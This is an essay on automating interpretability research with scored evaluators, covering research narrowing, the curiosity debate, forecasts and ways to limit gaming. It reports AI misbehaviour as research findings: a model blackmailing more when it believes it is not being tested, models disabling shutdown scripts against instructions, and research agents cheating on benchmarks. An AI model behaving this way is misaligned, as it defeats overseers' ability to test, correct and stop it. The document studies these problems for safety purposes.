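Researchers have good reasons to prefer questions whose answers can be scored, since they get results sooner and can show others their progress. If some important questions are hard to score, this preference will draw researchers away from them. A critic who claims that this harms the field also has to argue that researchers would otherwise have chosen better questions.

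The largest study of a similar effect covers the natural sciences. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, and it found about 311,000. They then used another model to place each paper in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics are close together. For a sample of papers at positions $p_i$, with average position $c$, they measured the breadth of topics as

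$$\text{extent} = \max_i \lVert p_i - c \rVert$$

The extent of a sample of papers is the distance from its centre to the paper furthest from it. The extent was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for other papers, and this held in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another. Meanwhile, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations.

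The finding most relevant to evaluators is that a topic's popularity and its priority for funders made almost no difference to where scientists used AI, but the amount of available data seemed to matter a lot. An evaluator could similarly determine where research agents can work at all.

The study is weaker evidence that AI has narrowed science as a whole. Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with other papers, and only 0.75% of the total were AI papers, so most research could have stayed as broad as before. Scientists may also have used AI on data-rich topics that they would have studied anyway, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Most of the AI in the study was older machine learning, not research agents, and the study excluded computer science, which includes interpretability.

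Some evidence suggests that machine learning research has narrowed. In 2021, Koch and colleagues studied dataset use between 2015 and 2020 and found that researchers working on the same kind of task increasingly relied on fewer datasets, many of which came from a few elite institutions. Shared datasets make results easier to compare, so some concentration is probably worth having. In interpretability, though, the choice of testbed can determine which method looks best, as the conflicting results on Matryoshka SAEs showed. Researchers would have missed that conflict if they had all used the same testbed.

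An AI tool can also broaden research. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied what happened after AlphaFold2 gave biologists predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins in July 2021. Basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. Hill and Stein found no similar shift in early drug development. Biologists also kept determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate, and seem to have used the predictions to help with this work.

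AlphaFold is an encouraging precedent because its developers had a good evaluator. Protein researchers had long run a regular contest in which teams predicted structures that experimenters had found but not yet published. Work on this measurable problem produced a tool that made neglected proteins easier to study. The two studies are compatible, since AI may draw scientists towards areas rich in data until a tool supplies data for the areas that lack it. An interpretability evaluator could help in a similar way if agents used it to develop a method that worked on many models and questions. A method that worked only on the evaluator's cases would not make the neglected questions easier to study.

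Defenders of measurement can also reply that taste and fashion steer fields without good scores. Potts (2025) recalls in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that AI researchers once mocked neural networks as a dead end and treated text generation as a niche topic. Reinforcement learning went very quickly from deeply unfashionable to extremely popular in 2022. Nanda and colleagues see a similar bias in interpretability, where researchers (including themselves) are drawn to elaborate techniques because such techniques are intellectually satisfying.

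This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that researchers would choose well if left alone, but it doesn't show that they choose better with scores. Tastes differ between laboratories, so some people keep working on unfashionable ideas, as a few did with neural networks. A shared score can push everyone in the same direction, and agents running on the same model may make this worse. In the weak-to-strong experiment, agents soon converged on similar ideas unless the researchers gave them different starting points.

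Agents weaken the objection in one respect. A human researcher who moves to a scored question has less time for other questions, but agents can add work on scored questions without taking anyone away from the rest. Whether unscored questions get less attention then depends on how human researchers use their time and who gets the computing power.

### The debate over curiosity

The claim that exploration loses people and money concerns how a field divides limited resources. It is a reason against evaluators only if the lost exploration would have been worth more than the scored work that replaces it.

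People argued about this at length after Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its case for a pragmatic approach in December 2025. Nanda and colleagues accept curiosity-driven projects but recommend limits on them. They advise researchers to start in a setting likely to matter, such as real misbehaviour by deployed models, and to explore for a fixed period. The team itself aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising. They then recommend looking for an objective task that confirms what the researchers think they have learned, and usually moving on if they can't find one.

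Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that planning around impact, comparative advantage and results within ten years steers people away from important science. He argued that open-ended curiosity often drives such science, and that the uses of the greatest breakthroughs are nearly impossible to predict. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying, before inventing their theories, to predict how those theories would change the world.

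Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more modest improvements, so people who think such work can substantially reduce the risks from AI should generally favour it. Ngo clarified that he wanted more "science-type" work, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and would let people know in advance that a solution would work. He contrasted this with engineering that might make models safer without letting anyone know that in advance. Shah replied that engineering in this sense includes much of what most people call science.

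Much of the disagreement is therefore about AI risk, and only partly about how discoveries happen. Ngo thinks work has to be principled to be reliably beneficial, and that relying on engineering means relying on luck. On that view, a useful steering vector is worth much less than a theory that explains when steering works. If Shah is right, many useful but poorly understood methods could together prevent a catastrophe, and waiting for a theory could waste time.

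Another commenter objected that curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI, and so had helped create the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand cognition, but that the field set this aside during the rise of deep learning to pursue more legible metrics. He admitted that such a story is easy to construct in hindsight. If he is right, interpretability researchers are now returning to a goal that the field gave up in pursuit of better scores.

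Nanda and colleagues anticipated the objection about breakthroughs. They accept that undirected exploration might produce the most important insights, and that some fraction of the field should pursue it. But they expect curiosity-driven work to be over-represented relative to its value, because many researchers enjoy it most, so they think the next researcher should probably move towards pragmatic work. They disagreed among themselves about how much exploration to support.

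They offer little evidence that exploration is over-represented, and say it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded. Their advice is also about what one additional researcher should do, so it weakens as more people follow it. Someone could have agreed with it in 2025 and still want more exploration once agents do much of the scored work.

The example of Newton and Darwin has a different weakness. We remember them because they succeeded, and nobody has counted the curious people who found nothing. Suppose a scored project reliably produces 1 unit of value, while an exploratory project has a 1% chance of producing 200 units and otherwise produces none. Exploration is then worth twice as much on average, but a funder who judged it by ten projects would see no successes about 90% of the time and might stop paying for it. If the chance of success were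 0.25%, exploration would be worth only half as much as the scored project, and ten failures would still be the most likely result. Neither side can therefore settle the argument with a handful of famous successes or recent disappointments.

Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, answered the DeepMind team with the history of glassmaking in Venice. By 1600, artisans on the island of Murano had learned to grind fine glass into lenses for spectacles. Bau compares this work to pragmatic interpretability. In 1609, Galileo used Murano glass to build a telescope and improved its magnification from three-fold to twenty-fold. The Venetian Senate doubled his salary because the telescope could reveal distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw moons around Jupiter.

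A reader objected that Galileo's curiosity was not idle, because he had long struggled with the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and edited the story. The corrected version is closer to what the DeepMind team recommends, except for the team's two-week limit. It also suggests a way to divide the work. An agent could have hill-climbed on magnification, which is easy to measure, but a magnification score would not have given anyone a reason to look at Jupiter.

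Fast agents might also harm exploration by solving problems before people have learned much from them. Willison (2026) quotes a warning from the mathematician Terence Tao that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it. Mathematicians may then have a reason to stop sharing promising ideas. Interpretability researchers are less exposed to this for now, because few of their questions are stated as precisely. Publishing a good evaluator removes some of that protection because it makes a question precise enough for agents to work on, which is also the reason to publish it.

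None of this shows how much exploration interpretability has lost. To find out, someone would have to track how the field divides funding, jobs and computing between scored and exploratory projects as evaluators spread. Even then, a fall in the share of exploratory work would be harmful only if that work had been more valuable than the scored work that replaced it, which is the hardest part to measure.

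### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a hard case for people who want evaluators to guide research, because free exploration exposed the model's misbehaviour. According to Nanda and colleagues, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic started out curious about what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, rather than trying to improve a score, and when they did, it blackmailed more.

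No obvious score would have led an agent to this result. The blackmail rate would have been a bad target because an agent could have raised it by making the model worse in any way, and the researchers needed it to remain an accurate measurement. Stopping the model from mentioning that it was in a test would have been a more sensible target. However, several steering vectors did this completely without leading to any blackmail, so an agent couldn't have used this score to choose which of them to investigate.

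The researchers also had to consider whether steering had revealed misbehaviour or caused it. Sonnet 4.5 might never have misbehaved in real use, and the vector might have contained a concept related to misalignment as well as the idea of a test. Nanda and colleagues don't think this happened, but they think it is important to check. An evaluator that only rewarded finding more misbehaviour would not have accounted for this possibility.

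Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much. A project on the "Assistant", the character that a chat model plays, followed the same pattern. The researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before they noticed that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to correspond to the Assistant. They arrived at questions with measurable answers only after that, such as whether strengthening this direction makes a model harder to jailbreak. Nanda and colleagues concede that the project might have gone nowhere if the team had looked for objective tasks at the start.

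They attribute the success of Lindsey's team partly to excellent research taste and partly to early access to new frontier models, where there was a lot left to discover. They think these are good reasons for the team to relax the usual limits on exploration, but don't expect them to apply to many other researchers. That seems plausible but is hard to test, because the team's successful projects are well known and there is no public count of its explorations that led nowhere.

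Measurement also deserves some credit in this case. The exploration mattered so much because a standard test had stopped working, and the change in the rate of misbehaviour made that importance obvious. Without any alignment tests, the team would have had much less to explain.

Once people understood the problem, they could also have built an evaluator for it. Researchers can already train open models to show evaluation awareness, by training them on made-up documents. They could train one to misbehave in 20% of cases when it thinks it is in real use and never when it thinks it is in a test. An agent would then look for a way to make the model behave during tests as it does in real use, and its score would be the remaining gap:

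$$\text{gap} = |\text{misbehaviour in steered tests} - \text{misbehaviour in real use}|$$

A vector that raised misbehaviour during tests to 18% would leave a gap of 2 points. One that only stopped the model from mentioning tests might leave the full 20 points, and one that raised misbehaviour to 45% would leave 25. The score would therefore penalise both hiding the problem and creating a new one. A vector could still match the overall rate by causing the wrong kinds of misbehaviour, so the evaluator should compare rates separately for different situations. Results on a model organism also may not transfer to natural models.

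Researchers might have been able to build this evaluator before exploring, since they had discussed evaluation awareness for years, although they saw only minor examples of it before 2025. An evaluator built without exploration might have rewarded the wrong thing, such as a model that no longer mentions tests, but the case doesn't show that exploration has to come first.

### Results that nobody understands

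A valid score on a well-chosen question can still leave people without an explanation. Critics who worry about this assume that human understanding is one goal of the research, that scores can rise without it, and that people will then accept the score instead.

Mathematicians have made this argument most forcefully. On 11 September 2026, Tao published a declaration that he and 24 other Fields Medal winners had signed (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 2026). *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026) reports that AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems a week earlier. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems, but regard solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

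Their argument has the form of Goodhart's law. In the past, solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, because people couldn't solve one without them. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until students could learn them from a textbook. AI companies can now announce solutions too quickly for much of this work to happen. The solutions are still correct, but they no longer show that anyone has understood something new.

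A failed attempt at a problem can still teach someone a lot. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He got nowhere near a proof, but while looking at the differences between successive cubes, he discovered that taking differences of successive $n$th powers $n$ times always gives $n!$. For example, the cubes 0, 1, 8, 27 and 64 have differences of 1, 7, 19 and 37. The differences between those numbers are 6, 12 and 18, and the next differences are always 6, which is $3!$. An evaluator that checked only for a proof would have given him zero.

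More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September. The signatures are good evidence of how mathematicians see their field, but the signatories didn't measure whether understanding had declined. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), M. Levent Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding but objects that its institutions have long rewarded people for publishing as much as possible. He argues that it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very good at what universities chose to reward. AI may have worsened a measurement problem that already existed.

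Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes a more fundamental objection in the same article. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, and some proofs are too long for one person to absorb. In his view, understanding is always selective, and formally verified machine proofs simply add to what people can build on. He compares this to satellite navigation, which lets people find their position without the expertise they once needed.

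This defence works better for mathematics than for interpretability. A computer can check that a proof is correct even if nobody understands it, and an engineer somewhere understands satellite navigation. Interpretability has nothing like a proof checker for explanations of large models. When a method gives a surprising answer about a model, researchers often need to understand the method to decide whether to believe it. If nobody understands the method, researchers lose one of the main ways to notice that its score was wrong.

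On the other hand, understanding is a means to an end in much of AI safety. Someone who mainly wants to prevent accidents could reasonably accept a tool like the Sonnet 4.5 vector without a full account of how it works. For someone like Bau, who thinks the most important aim of interpretability is to expand human insight, accepting the tool without that account would defeat much of the purpose of the work.

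In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (May 2026), Yogesh argues that pragmatic interpretability tries to both teach people how a model works and improve a chosen metric, but ends up serving only the metric. Methods that examine a model's internals take extra work, but they have to compete on the metric with simpler methods that ignore the internals. Projects therefore survive by winning this comparison, whether or not they taught anyone anything.

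Yogesh's main example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which train a language model to turn another model's activations into readable text. Anthropic acknowledged that researchers can't tell which part of an activation led to an explanation, and that the text might describe something that isn't there. A monitor using this method could report that a model was thinking about being in a test when it had no such thought. Yogesh concludes that the method fails as an account of the model and might also fail as a safety tool.

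Google DeepMind's experience with SAEs shows that the pressure Yogesh describes is real. But the team still values SAEs for discovery, so it didn't treat the metric as the only kind of progress. Natural language autoencoders are also a less clear example than they seem, because a tool with unreliable explanations can still generate good hypotheses, as long as someone tests them separately. The risk is that people will skip the tests because the explanations are so easy to read.

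Nanda and colleagues reply that a proxy task can itself test understanding. Researchers can use their explanation to predict the result of a new experiment, then run it to check. For example, an earlier study claimed that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether the model refuses harmful requests. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply, and it did.

Their investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro is another example. The model had to solve mathematics problems in an environment with a shutdown script, and it sometimes disabled the script to finish them, even when the researchers asked it to allow the shutdown. After reading the model's written reasoning, the team suspected that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and obey the request. If so, telling it that shutdown took priority should make it comply. With that instruction, the model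 complied every time.

This gave the researchers an objective result without reducing the research to a benchmark. They tested one change that their explanation had singled out, rather than trying to maximise compliance, which they could have done in many ways that explained nothing. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, which shows that a correct prediction about one model doesn't establish the same explanation for others.

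Predictions could give agents a score to improve, but an agent that chooses its own predictions will learn to choose safe ones, such as that a model will refuse an obviously dangerous request. The evaluator should therefore choose the experiments after the agent has submitted its explanation. It should also compare how accurately a second model predicts the results with and without the explanation, as Barez and colleagues suggest doing with people. If the second model is right 90% of the time without the explanation and 91% with it, the explanation adds very little. An explanation that raises accuracy from 55% to 85% adds much more, even though the final accuracy is lower.

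Even this test can reward something other than understanding. Nanda and colleagues point out that some teams in the original hidden-goal game could find the answer with what was essentially a clever search of the training documents. Similarly, an explanation might help a model make predictions by listing many similar cases, unless the evaluator penalizes length.

A language model may be able to make accurate predictions from an explanation that no person can follow, so its accuracy doesn't show that people have understood anything. An evaluator could use models for most of its tests and occasionally give the same explanations to people. If the models' predictions kept improving and the people's didn't, the agents would be producing explanations that only other models could use.

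## When to build evaluators, and who should build them

Tests that involve people take much longer to set up than tests that involve only models, so anyone planning an evaluator needs to know how much time is left. That depends on when agents will be able to do interpretability research and when they will be able to build good evaluators themselves.

### The automation forecast

The 2025 proposal for rewarding methods that help with unseen tasks included a forecast that agents would become able to do open-ended interpretability research, such as developing a new paradigm, between 2027 and 2030 (66% interval).

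The forecast relies on time horizons, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. METR times human experts on software tasks, runs an agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The 50% horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half. GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

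The author assumed that open-ended research would need a horizon $H$ of 40 to 1,000 hours, and that horizons would double every 100 to 250 days. If the current horizon is $H_0$ and the doubling time is $D$, then

$$\text{wait} = D \times \log_2\frac{H}{H_0}$$

Estimates that start from GPT-5 range from autumn 2026, with the most favourable inputs, to 2031, with the least favourable. The author's interval covers most of that range.

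Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 110 days. If a working week is 40 hours, agents have already reached the low end of the author's range. The high end is 25 times as long, or 4.6 more doublings.

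The answer now depends mostly on the doubling time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two earlier METR estimates, 131 days for the period since 2023 and 196 days for 2019 to 2025. Counting from November 2026:

| Doubling time | Horizon of 200 hours | Horizon of 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 110 days (latest) | August 2027 | April 2028 |
| 131 days | September 2027 | July 2028 |
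| 196 days | February 2028 | May 2029 |
| 250 days (slowest in the forecast) | June 2028 | January 2030 |

Taken at face value, the new measurements move the forecast towards its early end. Errors in the horizons would have little effect on this. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could make horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. At the latest pace, that would shift every date by only about four months.

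A more serious problem is that METR's software tasks may be a poor guide to research. They are self-contained and mostly have clear success criteria, and METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on the work OpenAI and Google give agents internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

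If a ratio of 33 also held at 50% success and never changed, agents would need about five more doublings, which would add 18 months to the dates in the top row. Naam thinks the gap is growing, so the delay could be longer. But an agent might not need a 1,000-hour horizon for a project that takes a person 1,000 hours. The forecaster notes that if parts of a project can run in parallel, only the longest sequential part may matter.

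Other forecasters expect general AI research to be automated soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, unless companies deliberately slow down, sometime in 2027 a company would be better off with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision.

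But evaluators could be useful well before any of these dates. The forecast is about agents that can develop new paradigms. For simpler work, such as Claude's overnight improvements to SAEs, the shortage of good, affordable evaluators already limits what agents can do.

### Starting now or waiting

The best reason to start building evaluators early is that checking an automatic score against human understanding requires slow studies with people. Agents can write the software and analyse the results, but they can't shorten the time participants need for reading.

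METR has a similar problem, because it pays professionals to attempt its tasks. A 1,000-hour task would occupy one person for 25 working weeks. At the latest rate of growth, agents' time horizons would triple in that time.

Christiano gives another reason in *Returning to ARC*. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. In that case, he expects people to gain months or years by slowing things down and to spend much of that time dealing with immediate threats. AI would speed up some work, but its conceptual research might still be "slop", optimised to look good in the short term. That would make it hard to take on ambitious projects unless people had already made them systematic. People might also struggle to understand AI's solutions in unfamiliar areas quickly enough to trust them.

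He makes this argument about ARC's theoretical research, but it applies well to evaluators. A good evaluator lets agents make progress in a vague research area, but deciding what it should reward is the kind of conceptual work he expects AI to do badly. If he is right, people who wait for better agents would still have to do the hardest part of the job themselves, and at the worst time.

He could be wrong about how long AI will be bad at this work. ARC regrets spending time on a formal problem that AI was about to become good at. Researchers who spend 2027 writing evaluation code by hand could easily make the same mistake.

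Early evaluators also become too easy as models improve. METR introduced time horizons in March 2025. A year later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) described the task suite as nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, so even someone close to the work underestimated how soon the suite would need longer tasks.

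An evaluator can also become obsolete because researchers lose interest in the methods it tests. Several of SAEBench's measures only make sense for methods that produce a dictionary of features, so they would be of little use if the next good method didn't produce one.

For these reasons, studies of what people can predict with different explanations should start now, while most of the engineering can wait until someone needs it. Researchers could use records from these studies to check new automatic scores even if the field abandoned SAEs. Test cases for one SAE design would no longer be useful in that case, and agents will probably soon write them with very little effort.

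### Agents that write benchmarks

METR's November update included a test of whether agents can replace people in this work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of them useful. However, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, while models were clearly below it a year earlier, so agents may soon be able to do this part of the work without people.

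*Aligning Autoresearch*, from Meta's research lab FAIR, examines more closely where people help. In its AutoBenchmark experiment, an agent running on Muse Spark 1.1 had to write benchmarks for research agents. Each benchmark had ten tasks, and the agent had ten rounds to improve it:

1. The agent writes the tasks, the grading rules and a reference solution. The solution has to score at least 0.9 under the agent's own grading, which shows that somebody can do the tasks.
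2. Two models inside the loop, Muse Spark itself and the weaker Muse Glimmer, attempt the tasks.
3. A judge model checks whether the benchmark is valid, correct, feasible and useful, and gives an overall verdict.
4. The next round starts from the hardest version that has passed every check so far.

The judge is necessary because an agent that only tried to make the solvers fail could write impossible tasks. The agent could also find tasks that are hard only for the two solvers in the loop. To detect this, the researchers tested Nemotron, a model from another company, after every round, and tested Claude Opus 5 on the final version. The agent never saw either model's results.

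The researchers varied how much direction the agent got from people. For Rebuttal Bench, it had to write tasks about whether an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism. These are the solvers' scores out of 100, where a lower score means a harder benchmark:

| Human direction | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron (outside the loop) | Claude Opus 5 (outside the loop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
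| None; the agent chose its own topic | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence about the topic | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and selected sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

Giving the agent detailed direction made the benchmark much harder for all four models, so the agent had not simply exploited the weaknesses of the two models in the loop. Giving it a one-sentence description made little difference, except for Opus 5. On a second benchmark, which tests whether models avoid research ideas that have already failed, detailed direction lowered Nemotron's score to 52, but Opus 5 still scored 84.4. The models tested from outside the loop therefore need to include a strong one, because a benchmark can otherwise appear to leave more room for improvement than it does.

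Advice also helped once the agent was stuck. On a benchmark about bugs that quietly make training worse, Muse Spark still scored above 92 after five rounds. The researchers then split the run in two and gave one copy of the agent three instructions: make the job take several hours, use complete files instead of excerpts, and grade by testing how the repaired code behaves. Muse Spark's final score was 64.2 with this advice and 88.1 without it. None of the instructions changed what the benchmark measured, so human judgement was useful for building the benchmark as well as for choosing its goal.

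The judge model found faults that the scores could not have revealed. One benchmark leaked its answers into files the solvers could read. Another included well-known programming mistakes the solvers had probably memorised. In a third case, the agent cited a book chapter but had saved only a website's home page. Checks like these are tedious for people, and agents can already do many of them.

These results probably overstate how much human judgement contributed. Detailed instructions came with selected sources, and the researchers did not test the two separately. Only one run had no human direction, and the agent chose the topic for that run, so the topic may explain some of the difference.

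A harder benchmark isn't necessarily a better one. Muse Spark wrote the tasks, attempted them, graded the answers and judged the benchmark's quality, so a misunderstanding could have gone unnoticed at every step. The tasks were also hard for Nemotron and Opus 5, but that doesn't show that success on them would mean anything. The researchers say that deciding which problems are worth making difficult is "a judgment we do not yet know how to delegate".

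For interpretability, people would have to decide, for example, whether a label is good if it predicts when a feature is active but doesn't explain what the model uses the feature for. An agent could write thousands of cases under either definition of a good label, but a person still has to choose the definition and check on real cases that it rewards what they wanted.

### How to spend a researcher-year

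A researcher with a free year could build an evaluator, invent a method or explore without a fixed goal. Inventing a method is the weakest choice when a good score already exists. Agents cost $4 an hour in Anthropic's August study, so 2,000 hours of their work would cost about $8,000 in model fees, far less than a researcher's salary. People would still have an advantage on problems that need an idea the agents can't reach by combining known methods. But without a good score, a researcher working on such a problem will find it hard to show that the method works.

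Many agents can use the same evaluator, so it can be more valuable than a method, but a bad one can also waste far more effort than a bad method. FIND had thousands of functions and a clear scoring rule, but it did not produce the general progress its makers hoped for. A year spent on an evaluator is therefore worthwhile only if much of it goes into checking whether higher scores lead to something people want.

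Exploration is better when nobody yet knows what to measure, as was true before researchers found the hidden misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A sensible plan might be to explore until a question becomes clear, then build an evaluator for it and leave most of the search for methods to agents. But someone with unusually good taste in questions should probably keep exploring.

Someone who decides to build an evaluator could start with a proposal by Barez in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a University of Oxford research agenda, to judge explanations by whether they help experts catch a model's mistakes and decide faster. For example, a model might diagnose a tired patient with iron deficiency because the deficiency is common at that age. A doctor who reads this explanation and knows that the pattern doesn't hold for the patient's group can reject the diagnosis.

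This test is closer to the real goal than most automatic scores, but it needs to penalize excessive doubt. If 20 of 100 diagnoses are wrong, an explanation that makes doctors reject all 100 would catch every mistake, so the score also has to count how many of the 80 correct diagnoses they reject. Each measurement takes an expert's time, so researchers couldn't use this test for hill-climbing. Finding out which automatic scores agree with it would be a good use of a researcher-year.

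### Limiting the harm of a bad score

Even a carefully validated evaluator will have faults that appear only when agents optimise against it. Four precautions can limit the damage, though each has a drawback.

Evaluators should keep whole families of tests hidden, because new examples of a familiar kind may not be enough to prevent gaming. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's main source of tasks had published a description of each one, and that one range of task lengths had very few tasks, many of them cybersecurity contests. A company could have raised its model's horizon by training on such contests, although there is no evidence that one did. New families seem to help, since the repair script that Li and colleagues wrote for known faults did badly on new types of fault.

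If the tests are hidden, outsiders can't find mistakes in them. A trusted second team could inspect them, but that would take more people. Someone also has to limit how often agents use the tests, to avoid the leaderboard problem that Blum and Hardt described.

An agent gains less from a loophole in one score when the evaluator uses several unrelated scores. This fits Anthropic's August study, in which only the methods developed against several benchmarks generalised. How much the agent gains also depends on how the evaluator combines the scores. Suppose a method scores 0.2 on four tests, and an agent finds a loophole that raises one score to 1. The ordinary average rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and the geometric mean rises to 0.3. The lowest score stays at 0.2, but an evaluator that used only the lowest score would give no credit for real progress on the other tests.

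Running several tests multiplies the compute needed, which is already a problem for SAEs. Four tests that use the same judge model may also all give high scores to the same misleading phrase, so they would give much less protection than four independent tests would.

Researchers should also plan when to retire an evaluator. If its hardest tasks are eight times as long as the best agent's horizon, agents will catch up after three doublings, which is about 11 months at the latest pace of progress. METR's experience suggests this is a realistic lifetime. Retirement makes new results harder to compare with old ones, so researchers have to run some agents on both versions. They also have to start building the replacement long before the old test fails. A fixed retirement date may be too early or too late, so it would be safer to set one but retire the evaluator sooner if it stops separating good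 methods from bad ones, or if its scores rise while a separate measure stays flat.

Finally, the builders should hire people and use agents to try to break the evaluator before anyone relies on it. They could reward an agent for getting a high score without doing the work, fix each loophole it finds, and repeat. This will not find every loophole, since the agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment found new ways to cheat after the researchers had fixed the old ones.

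Somebody therefore has to keep looking for cheating after release, and current models can't be trusted to do this alone. *Aligning Autoresearch* includes HackBench, a test in which a model reads the full record of a research agent's work and has to identify the commands the agent used to cheat. Some of the cheating is real, and the researchers inserted the rest into honest records so they would know the right answers. A typical record has 264 commands, and the cheating may involve only a few of them. All eight models tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, missed some of the cheating.

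Human checks are slower but still seem necessary. METR uses models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them. A full evaluation of one model typically takes at least one to two weeks. That is manageable for a few important models a year, but an agent hill-climbing on interpretability might produce hundreds of candidate methods in that time. People could review only the winning methods and a random sample of the rest, but the agent may already have built on a cheat that nobody detected.
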